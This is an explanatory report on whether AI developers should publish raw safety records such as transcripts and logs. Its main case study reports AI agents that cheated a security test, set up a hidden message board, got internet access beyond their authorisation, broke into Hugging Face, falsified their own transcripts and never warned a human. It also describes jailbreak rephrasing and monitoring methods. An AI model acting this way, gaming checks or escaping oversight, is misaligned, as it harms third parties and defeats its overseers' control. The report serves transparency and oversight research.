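# Public disclosure of raw AI safety evidence and its effect on public concern

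## What is raw AI safety evidence, and what does the public usually see instead?

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, willingness to help with harm, and behaviour that nobody asked for. Raw safety evidence is the original records of these tests, before anyone has summarised, selected or edited them. Most people never see these records. Instead, they see a written report by the developer or by a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or investigates its incidents. The best-known written report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

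### The records themselves

A transcript, also called an evaluation log, is the step-by-step record of one model run. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says transcripts usually contain the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the commands it sends to software tools, and the tools' output. The reasoning that a model writes out as it works is called its chain of thought, and companies usually do not show it in full. In one AISI transcript, a model that could not find the program it was supposed to take apart ended its attempt with a letter that began "My dearest friend". AISI blacked out the name of the target before publishing the passage. Removing or paraphrasing part of a record before others see it is called redaction.

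A red-team recording is a text, audio or video record of testers trying to make a model behave harmfully. For example, a tester might ask for a nerve agent recipe and be refused, then ask again as a chemistry examiner, then as a novelist, then one step at a time, until the model answers on the ninth attempt. The recording would include all nine attempts and the answer. The public usually sees only a short summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra claims that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a safeguard) than its predecessor and mentions internal and external testing, but it doesn't include any test sessions.

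An interpretability output is a measurement or picture of what is happening inside a model. Researchers isolate "features", which are patterns of internal activity, and label each one according to the text that activates it most strongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, contains several such pictures. One comes from a training exercise in which the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As the model reasoned about this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

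### From a test run to a published sentence

Anthropic describes how the file-emptying episode got from the original run to the published account. It began as one of the transcripts that the company sampled during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. Software then recorded the highest reading that each monitored feature reached in each transcript. These readings measure how strongly a feature registered but not what happened in the transcript, so nobody could tell from them that the deletion tool was missing because of a bug in the exercise.

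The software flagged only transcripts whose peak feature activation fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set, so it excluded those with lower peaks, whatever the model had done in them. A system built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic discarded clusters in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading a text about guilt, and staff read the most concerning of the rest. These clusters are the closest thing to an internal summary, but outsiders cannot check the discarded ones for mistakes.

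The public ends up with a paragraph and a figure about one of three episodes that the card presents as examples from this monitoring. Readers don't see the rest of the transcript or the similar cases they would need to judge whether the episode is typical. But in the paragraph, Anthropic also explains the bug and notes that emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, which a reader of the transcript alone might well have missed.

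Detail is also lost when a developer condenses the body of a system card into its summary. The summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions of the model broke rules and then tried to hide it. That sentence doesn't give the total number of interactions, and ten million interactions could include nearly a hundred such cases. In the summary for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reduced its interpretability work on reckless actions to a single clause, that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

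### What a pass rate leaves out

For most tests, the report gives only the share of runs that passed. To examine what this leaves out, AISI reviewed 6,390 of its own transcripts. They came from nine models by two unnamed developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, security puzzles in which an agent must recover a hidden string from a practice system. The headline measure was the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, progress looked steady, and the newest model from each developer reached 55%.

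Staff then read a sample of failed runs, recorded the length and type of messages, and had another language model search for particular statements. In about 30% of the runs by one model, labelled B4, nearly every message was some form of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typed most of these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate counts such a run as a failure, just as it does when a model tries hard but lacks the skill, so it can understate how dangerous a model is. B4 may be a considerably better hacker than its score suggests, and AISI could not say how much better. Other models stopped working on the task and told the user that it was impossible or handed the work back.

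AISI concedes that the search was rough. The scanning model read one message at a time, and staff only spot-checked its verdicts. AISI also kept the transcripts private, so its study is itself a written report. A shorter version for general readers followed, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, in which one agent refuses in 10% of attempts and "another" triggers its developer's policy detector in 30%. In the full study, both figures belong to the same model, B5, and the second is 31%. The short version omits B4's much higher refusal rate, the most serious fault AISI found. Transcripts described in the full study as "upwards of 10,000 words" are "the length of an entire novel" in the short version. These look like ordinary mistakes made in shortening the study, but a reader with only the short version could not catch them.

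The problem persists with newer models. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline help desk. Half of the benchmark's 50 tasks were faulty. Removing them raised the average score, roughly the share of tasks that a model gets right in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Two older models in the set, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same score, but a pushy customer could talk one of them into breaking the airline's rules about four times as often as the other. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that any outcome measure gives the same mark to an agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly as to one that never considered it.

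### Tests before and after safeguards

Company safety reports sometimes omit a whole test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, distinguishes a model without safeguards, which refuses nothing, from the same model after training and filters have made it refuse some requests. Testing the unguarded version indicates what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could do with it, while testing the guarded version indicates what an ordinary user could get. The paper's survey of company reports found both results for OpenAI's o1. Google had tested only the guarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had tested only a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models. Meta had published one vague sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1.

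An experiment by Bowen and colleagues illustrates the problem. Companies don't release models without safeguards, so the researchers estimated underlying knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the public models rarely refuse. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone trying to make a weapon might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Refusal rates alone would also mislead, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored much lower on knowledge (55% and 45%).

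With 39 questions, each one is worth more than two percentage points, and the stand-in for an unguarded model is only an approximation, so the ranking is weak evidence. The argument does not depend on it. The FAR.AI group asks for full results to be shared with government institutes in confidence, and for everyone else to get summaries. That would fill a gap in the reports without showing the public any raw records.

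### What developers publish in 2026

The AISI and FAR.AI studies are based on models that developers have since replaced, and reporting has also changed. In 2025, a common complaint was that developers published safety reports late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

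By 2026, some companies were publishing a lot of safety evidence. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card runs to more than 240 pages. It draws on both a guarded and a "helpful only" version of the model, and includes transcript excerpts and results from outside groups, including government organisations. The FAR.AI group wants companies to go further and report results from both versions for the same test. OpenAI's cards are shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

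A short summary can still include unflattering findings. In its seven-point overview of Astra, OpenAI admits that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview also reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated tasks, but it shows none of the flagged runs. The company's own documents differ in what they include. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, reports that the launch announcement omitted independent tests that OpenAI describes in the system card. In those tests, Astra created fake identities and tried, in simulation, to slip malicious code into software that other people maintain. Summaries can also leave out nearly all the detail of outside work. Anthropic's September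 2026 card gives one sentence to testing by METR, a well-known third-party evaluator, saying that the findings were "consistent with this assessment".

A long system card is no substitute for the underlying records either. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation because it came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered a web-search score from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better review found three more runs with unintended solutions. These corrections are small and reflect well on the company, but someone without the records probably could not have made them.

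### Degrees of release

Publication is not a matter of all or nothing. A record can reach five different circles of readers.

| Degree of release | Who can read the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full public release | Anyone | Run logs on the leaderboards of the coding benchmarks SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench |
| Selected excerpts | Anyone, but only the parts that the holder picks | The file-emptying episode in Anthropic's card |
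| Access for vetted outsiders | Approved researchers and third-party evaluators | The gated access to logs that Kirgis and colleagues propose |
| Access for regulators | Government bodies | The confidential disclosure that Bowen and colleagues propose |
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | Training transcripts that Anthropic sampled and did not flag |

The full releases in the table concern ordinary programming tasks, while tests that bear on weapons or loss of control appear lower down. The law can keep records of such tests from being fully released. A company may claim a record as a trade secret, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A government may classify it, formally restricting access because release could damage national security. A record, or information about it, may also get out through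 a whistleblower channel, which lets an insider report wrongdoing or danger with some legal protection against retaliation. Access to a model does not by itself give evaluators access to its developer's records, and the terms they work under vary.

Even after a full release, most people would not read the whole record. The guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) says reading every transcript in a large set is impractical and recommends sampling, for example from narrow failures and suspiciously quick successes. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found it infeasible to review all its transcripts manually and used language models to search them for cheating. Someone always has to select what gets read, but a public archive at least lets other people make their own selection.

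### Persuasion and verification

People who call for more disclosure tend to conflate two claims. One, the persuasion claim, is that raw evidence raises public concern more than a report of the same facts does. Public concern here means what polls measure as worry about AI, the perceived likelihood of severe harm, or the priority people give to the issue, and any of these can change without the others. Support for the persuasion claim has to come from comparing formats that present the same facts, because bad news can worry people in any format. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* found "worrying signs" in the written card alone.

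The verification claim is that raw evidence lets outsiders check the report. Outsiders can do some checking from the text alone. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outsider's close reading, concludes that several of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant. But a reader with only the text can criticise the reasoning and still has to take the facts on trust. Readers may also suspect a company of exaggerating. Out-Law News reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, some commentators wondered whether it was all a stunt to show off powerful products. Complete records would help to settle whether a company is exaggerating the dangers of its models or understating them.

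Evidence can trouble readers without helping them verify anything, and the reverse is also possible. A picture of a "guilt" feature activating as a model empties files might badly trouble a reader, who could verify almost nothing with it because Anthropic chose both the label and the episode. Checking the τ-Bench logs doubled a published average, but few people will worry about an airline help desk.

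More detail can also calm a reader. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had attacked real targets on the open internet during a set of 122 runs in its own cyber tests. The software developer Simon Willison read the technical report behind the announcement and noticed that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. He wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

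## How much of the record came out after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. In the seven weeks after the attack, the public learned a lot about these records, nearly all of it from written accounts by people who had read them.

### The attack

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses, with the safeguards used in its public products switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that the experts who built the test suspected a few of the tasks were impossible, that OpenAI's models came to the same conclusion, and that this appears to have led them to cheat. The agents communicated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's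 systems, gained internet access and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of material about the test. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, and it announced this the next day.

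### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first public account on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face used language models to turn a log of more than 17,000 events into a timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. The company published only a summary of the log.

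A fuller reconstruction followed in Hugging Face's technical timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that the attackers had used. Because the logs were records of actions, the company had to work out the motive. "As far as we were able to infer", it wrote, the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the tasks. People who later read the agents' chains of thought came to a somewhat different view of the motive.

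### OpenAI's account, in instalments

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. The article included the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?", which Hugging Face could not have answered from its own logs. An OpenAI spokesperson promised to publish "a technical report of our learnings for everyone" but gave no date. The day before, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was ongoing.

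In a post on X, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the traces (transcripts) of the "rogue" agents and for $100 million in computing power for work on cyber defence (Ticong, 2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that he had personally asked OpenAI for redacted traces. He also said that he did not understand why leading AI companies were not already analysing such logs themselves, which he called "101 of agent monitoring".

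OpenAI released its account piece by piece. On 28 July it named the software its agents had used to reach the internet, a package-management service called Artifactory. Hugging Face had mentioned only an unspecified package-management service, and Fortune (2026) cited this gap as a reason for OpenAI and everyone else involved to release more. Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI could say what had happened before the agents reached them.

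On 5 August OpenAI gave a last-minute talk at the Black Hat security conference, and the video came out the next day. In the talk, OpenAI traced the events back to May, when agents in training had already begun using unsanctioned message boards. It also disclosed that agents had continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. Willison built a timeline from the video. His favourite detail was that OpenAI found out by accident that it was responsible, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

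OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, described events in the months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

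Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's admission that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response, although a team inside the company had seen the board in use six weeks before. An outsider would need the alerts and the staff's own messages to see what the staff on call had in front of them on 27 June and to judge whether the lapse was understandable.

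### The terms of the outside investigation

Three people from outside OpenAI read a large part of the raw record. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their access in detail.

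The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the main message board, whose 1.2 million entries reduced to just over 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the research model that had led the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

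OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators saw little from before 7 July. They read only one transcript from that earlier period, and OpenAI told them that its move to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July had erased the messages on the old board. But OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old installation's storage, so those messages may still exist.

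The investigators left out roughly 80,000 of the latest entries in their copy of the board. The copy ran to 19 July, but they ended their graphs at 13 July because anything later was out of scope.

They also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked to include the last question. The test was partly to blame, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation was.

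OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the redaction. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The two sides exchanged drafts from 1 to 24 August, and the report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

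### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators received the 1,300 transcripts in stages. OpenAI gave them about 80 on their first visit, and about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider collection that would let them confirm they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take much longer.

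On the second visit, the investigators checked how much their transcripts were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, but only three of those came from agents in the transcripts they held. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger check and put the share at roughly 30%. The investigators reported that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. Because some transcripts break off early or have gaps, they estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

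The three specialists changed their findings after seeing the fuller set of transcripts on their third visit. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, meant a phase of some project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. They also discovered only on that visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. Although they had raw chains of thought to read, they had misread a central part of the story because somebody else had chosen which transcripts they saw. The public excerpts come from a much smaller selection.

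Even the larger set was too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the less involved of the two OpenAI models in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking label, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked Sol to review the case again, it replied that its first account might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators caught this error but expect that they missed others, and they could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

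They also lost access to the records whenever they left the building. They did much of the writing elsewhere and could not go back to check them. In one footnote they admit that they no longer know which agent wrote a passage they quote. In another they say that they combined two fragments into one message and are not certain that the fragments belong together.

### Quotations, paraphrases and counts

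The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed at most 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, putting the paraphrases in curly brackets and marking any part whose meaning they were unsure of with angle brackets.

The public report quotes one agent and paraphrases another describing much the same event, coming across the message board. The quoted agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The paraphrase begins with the word "Excitement" in square brackets, followed by a calm description of what the agent had found. Readers can decide for themselves whether "OH MY GOD!" reflects excitement, alarm or a habit picked up from human text, but in the paraphrase the investigators have already made that decision.

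Some conclusions depend on an agent's exact words, which outside readers don't always have. Wijk and colleagues found that agents knew the attack was out of bounds and occasionally had ethical doubts about it. They support the first claim with a direct quote from an agent: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But one of their examples of ethical doubt is a paraphrase, in which an agent asks whether a step is "ethical and in scope". Outside readers can't tell whether the agent used the word "ethical" or the investigators supplied it, which matters for judging whether these models weigh right and wrong or only check the rules of the task. The investigators were aware of this risk, and in one case they neither quoted nor paraphrased a passage because they were not sure what it meant and did not want to give a false sense of precision.

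The limit of thirty applied only to chains of thought, so messages from the board appear in their original wording, with some details cut. Most people would learn little from them without the investigators' explanations. The first message meant for other agents reads "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". According to the investigators, the agent that wrote it had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for suggestions.

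Thirty excerpts from 1,300 transcripts also cannot show how common something is. Readers need counts for that, and the investigators' counts changed the picture of the incident more than any quotation did. Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in the part of the timeline that Schneier quotes, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. Of the ten hits, between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents warned a human.

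Counts have a weakness too, because they depend on what someone decides to include. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, while earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. Descriptions without numbers are worse because they are less precise. Fortune wrote that "a few" ExploitGym tasks might be impossible, while Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators put the share of target programs that cannot be broken into by the required method at 30–40%.

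OpenAI removed details of how much computing budget individual agents had left, so one excerpt contains the phrase "[very large budget left]" where the agent had written something more exact. According to Fortune, OpenAI says in its own report only that some of the budgets were "far beyond" what its outside customers get. That gives readers little basis for judging whether a customer could set off something similar. OpenAI also withheld the number of times the agents' computing environments had restarted. The investigators write that they may have rounded those figures in a way that they are deliberately not describing.

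Hugging Face, which had only the agents' actions to go on, inferred that they were after the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They had Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So Hugging Face was not far off, and the correction may be less certain than the summary suggests, though someone with the same 100 transcripts could settle the question.

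### The demand for the logs

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to "publicly release the logs regarding the incident" and to answer 23 questions by 24 August. In one question they asked for the task prompt, the scoring incentives and the agents' reasoning traces, though they allowed OpenAI to "characterize in detail" what the traces showed instead of providing them. Unlike a subpoena, the letter was not legally binding.

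OpenAI replied on 31 August to Casar's request for records. In his answer of 2 September, Casar (2026) writes that the company had pointed him to existing accounts, namely its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the METR and Redwood assessment, and technical reports by Hugging Face and by JFrog, which makes Artifactory. He called the response "insufficient" and listed what he still lacked, including the number of times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the data and credentials the agents took, and the task prompt. He wrote of the prompt and the scoring incentives, "Both reports describe them; neither releases them".

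The prompt is a good test of what a company gains by withholding evidence. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told the agent to use only one specified weakness and that it would fail if it did anything else. That counts against the models, and publishing a short text would let readers check whether the description is fair. Releasing the whole prompt might help other people's agents cheat on ExploitGym, but OpenAI could have published the instructions without the technical details.

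Casar made some mistakes. He wrote that agents had tried to alter their logs "to avoid detection". In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. Casar also wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after both the June and July alarms, but it briefly paused some of them after the July alarm. Anyone can correct these mistakes using the published reports, without seeing any transcripts.

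Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI for full responses by 15 September and for the release of its future findings. He sent a similar complaint to Anthropic, which had also had security incidents. Anthropic had not released its logs either, according to his office's announcement, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The letters show that neither company had met the request by 2 September, but not whether fuller logs have come out since.

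### Was the inquiry too confined?

Casar told Altman, "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release." He objected that the investigators had not seen everything the models produced, and that the dates covered excluded both the message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The complaint about missing material is the weaker of the two, because by the end the investigators had most of what they needed from the agreed dates, and they measured what was missing. The limits on dates and questions are more serious. In July METR had published a description of what an independent investigation could cover, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigation covered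 none of these. The question about training was an obvious one to look into, because one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded working together in certain cases. OpenAI's blog post confirms that it lets models delegate work to one another in a fraction of its training and tests. If the researcher is right, training may partly explain why 700 agents joined a common project, but the records that would show this are from the months that OpenAI left out.

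Wijk and colleagues argue that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and answered their questions during a very busy month. When they showed that the first transcripts were too few, OpenAI gave them more. They published this embarrassing episode, along with the finding that no agent had warned a human. Without their work, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of almost everything that happened inside the company.

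In a footnote, they also admit to a conflict of interest. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage those companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The investigators deserve credit for saying so, but readers cannot find out which judgement calls they mean. The effect is more likely to be in the tone, the emphasis and the choice of which cuts to contest than in the reported number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. More days on site would not have removed the problem, because investigators who come by invitation will always want to be invited back. Publishing the transcripts, even with cuts, would help because other people could then look for anything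 the investigators had played down. The exercise deserves most of METR's praise as a precedent for letting outsiders in, but the public saw only thirty short excerpts, and another company could easily release that much while hiding something worse.

### Messages on a public wiki

In another case, agents' messages were on a public German wiki, where anyone could read them without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could not limit how much journalists quoted or choose which dates they looked at. It confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Although the messages were public, somebody had to notice them, understand that AI agents had written them, and ask before there was an official explanation.

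The wiki also contains only what the agents posted. To learn why they posted it, a reader would need their chains of thought, for which the public again depends on the developer. Still, the wiki is evidence on whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern, one of the questions Wijk and colleagues had to leave out. Several OpenAI researchers had told them that the models involved had tended to set up various improvised message boards since at least May.

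## Do raw records persuade people more than written reports?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to see either the raw record of an AI safety test or a written report of the same facts. The existing evidence on whether raw records are more persuasive is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments on political videos, brain scans and articles about AI, and from surveys of people before and after they encountered an argument that AI is dangerous.

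These studies measured different outcomes, and raw evidence could affect one without affecting the others. Someone who reads an agent's transcript from the Hugging Face attack might become more certain that the attack happened, understand it better, worry more about AI, or start to support a new law. A security specialist could be certain that a transcript is genuine and follow every step, but still find nothing alarming.

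### Video against a transcript

The most useful comparison of formats comes from politics. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reported two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans, one using 48 political advertisements and the other using 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of several messages, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the video, read a transcript of it or see nothing. The transcript included every spoken word and described the important visuals, so viewers and readers got the same information.

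People who had watched or read a message rated how strongly they believed that the event in it had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free tuition at public colleges. Everyone, including people who had seen no message, rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim, in this case that tuition should be free.

Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event was real by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but it raised agreement with the claim by only 0.08 and 0.11. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the transcript's readers are above some threshold, such as "fairly sure", a rise of 0.27 standard deviations would put about 11 more people in every hundred above it, while a rise of 0.1 would add four.

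Across all 72 clips, video's largest effect on agreement was smaller than its smallest effect on belief, so a few odd clips do not explain the gap. Video made no measurable difference to people's interest in learning more, and in the advertising experiment it raised their rating of the topic's importance by only 0.04.

However, Wittenberg and colleagues compared video with full transcripts, which are also raw records, so neither group read a summary. They note that a news article or opinion piece may be more compelling than a rote transcription, in which case their experiments would exaggerate the advantage of video. Similarly, a written report on an AI incident might well worry people more than the raw logs would, because a skilled writer can take the worst moment from a thousand pages of logs and put it in the first paragraph.

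Reading a transcript raised agreement by 0.07 in one experiment and 0.14 in the other, compared with seeing nothing. Watching a video instead of reading the transcript raised it by about as much again. If the same holds for AI incidents, whether people read an account at all may matter as much as its format.

### When people doubt the record

The larger effect on belief could still matter for AI, because some people doubt that the incidents are real. Few viewers would have doubted that Sanders called for free tuition, but some commentators wondered whether the Hugging Face attack was a stunt. They could worry about the attack only if they believed it was real, and a more believable record might convince them.

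But AI records may not get the same benefit as a clip of a senator, whose face and voice viewers can judge. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports that people can tell real speeches from fabricated ones more easily in video than in transcripts. Most records of AI agents are text, and a video of a run would mainly show text appearing on a screen. Anybody could type a convincing imitation, so a sceptical reader would have to trust whoever released the record, much as a reader of a report trusts its writer.

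Spotting fakes is also different from believing what one sees. The deepfake researchers note that a person could, in principle, sort true from false accurately while still tending to believe the false. An experiment on AI records would need to test both whether people believe a genuine transcript and whether they reject an invented one.

### Pictures of brains and pictures of models

Interpretability outputs may also persuade people because a technical picture makes a claim look more scientific. Psychologists have studied this with brain scans. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students found a neuroscience news story more persuasive with a brain scan image than with a bar chart or no image. According to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013), the popular press often cited the result, and scholars cited it about 40 times a year, before anyone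 had checked whether the effect was real.

After their attempts to build on the finding failed, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment that had produced McCabe and Castel's largest effect. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* reports ten new experiments, in which a total of 1,971 people read a BBC news story claiming that brain scans can detect criminals. Some saw the story alone, and others saw it beside a picture of activity in the brain's frontal lobes. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector.

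In McCabe and Castel's experiment, the picture raised agreement by 0.26 points. When Michael and colleagues pooled the old data with their own, the estimate fell to 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Ratings in most of the ten experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the pooled effect is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. That is close to the effect of video on agreement. Only one of the ten experiments, with 68 members of the public, gave a statistically significant result on its own.

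To test whether readers had become wary of neuroscience since 2008, the same team repeated another experiment from that year, in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues had added irrelevant neuroscience wording to bad explanations of human behaviour. The wording still made the explanations more satisfying, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale when the original result and five replications were pooled (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). Michael's team suggest that a picture may add little once an article's wording has swayed the reader. Later research also mostly suggests a small overall effect that is larger for words than for pictures.

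Anthropic's picture of the "guilt" feature also combined a graph with words. If the parallel holds, most of the persuasive effect would come from the label, which a written report can include without the graph. Michael's team also speculate that a technical image does not help people who cannot connect it to something they already know. They write that a brain image may be no more helpful than "an ink blot" to someone who does not know where the frontal lobes are. Few members of the public could make more sense of a chart of feature activations.

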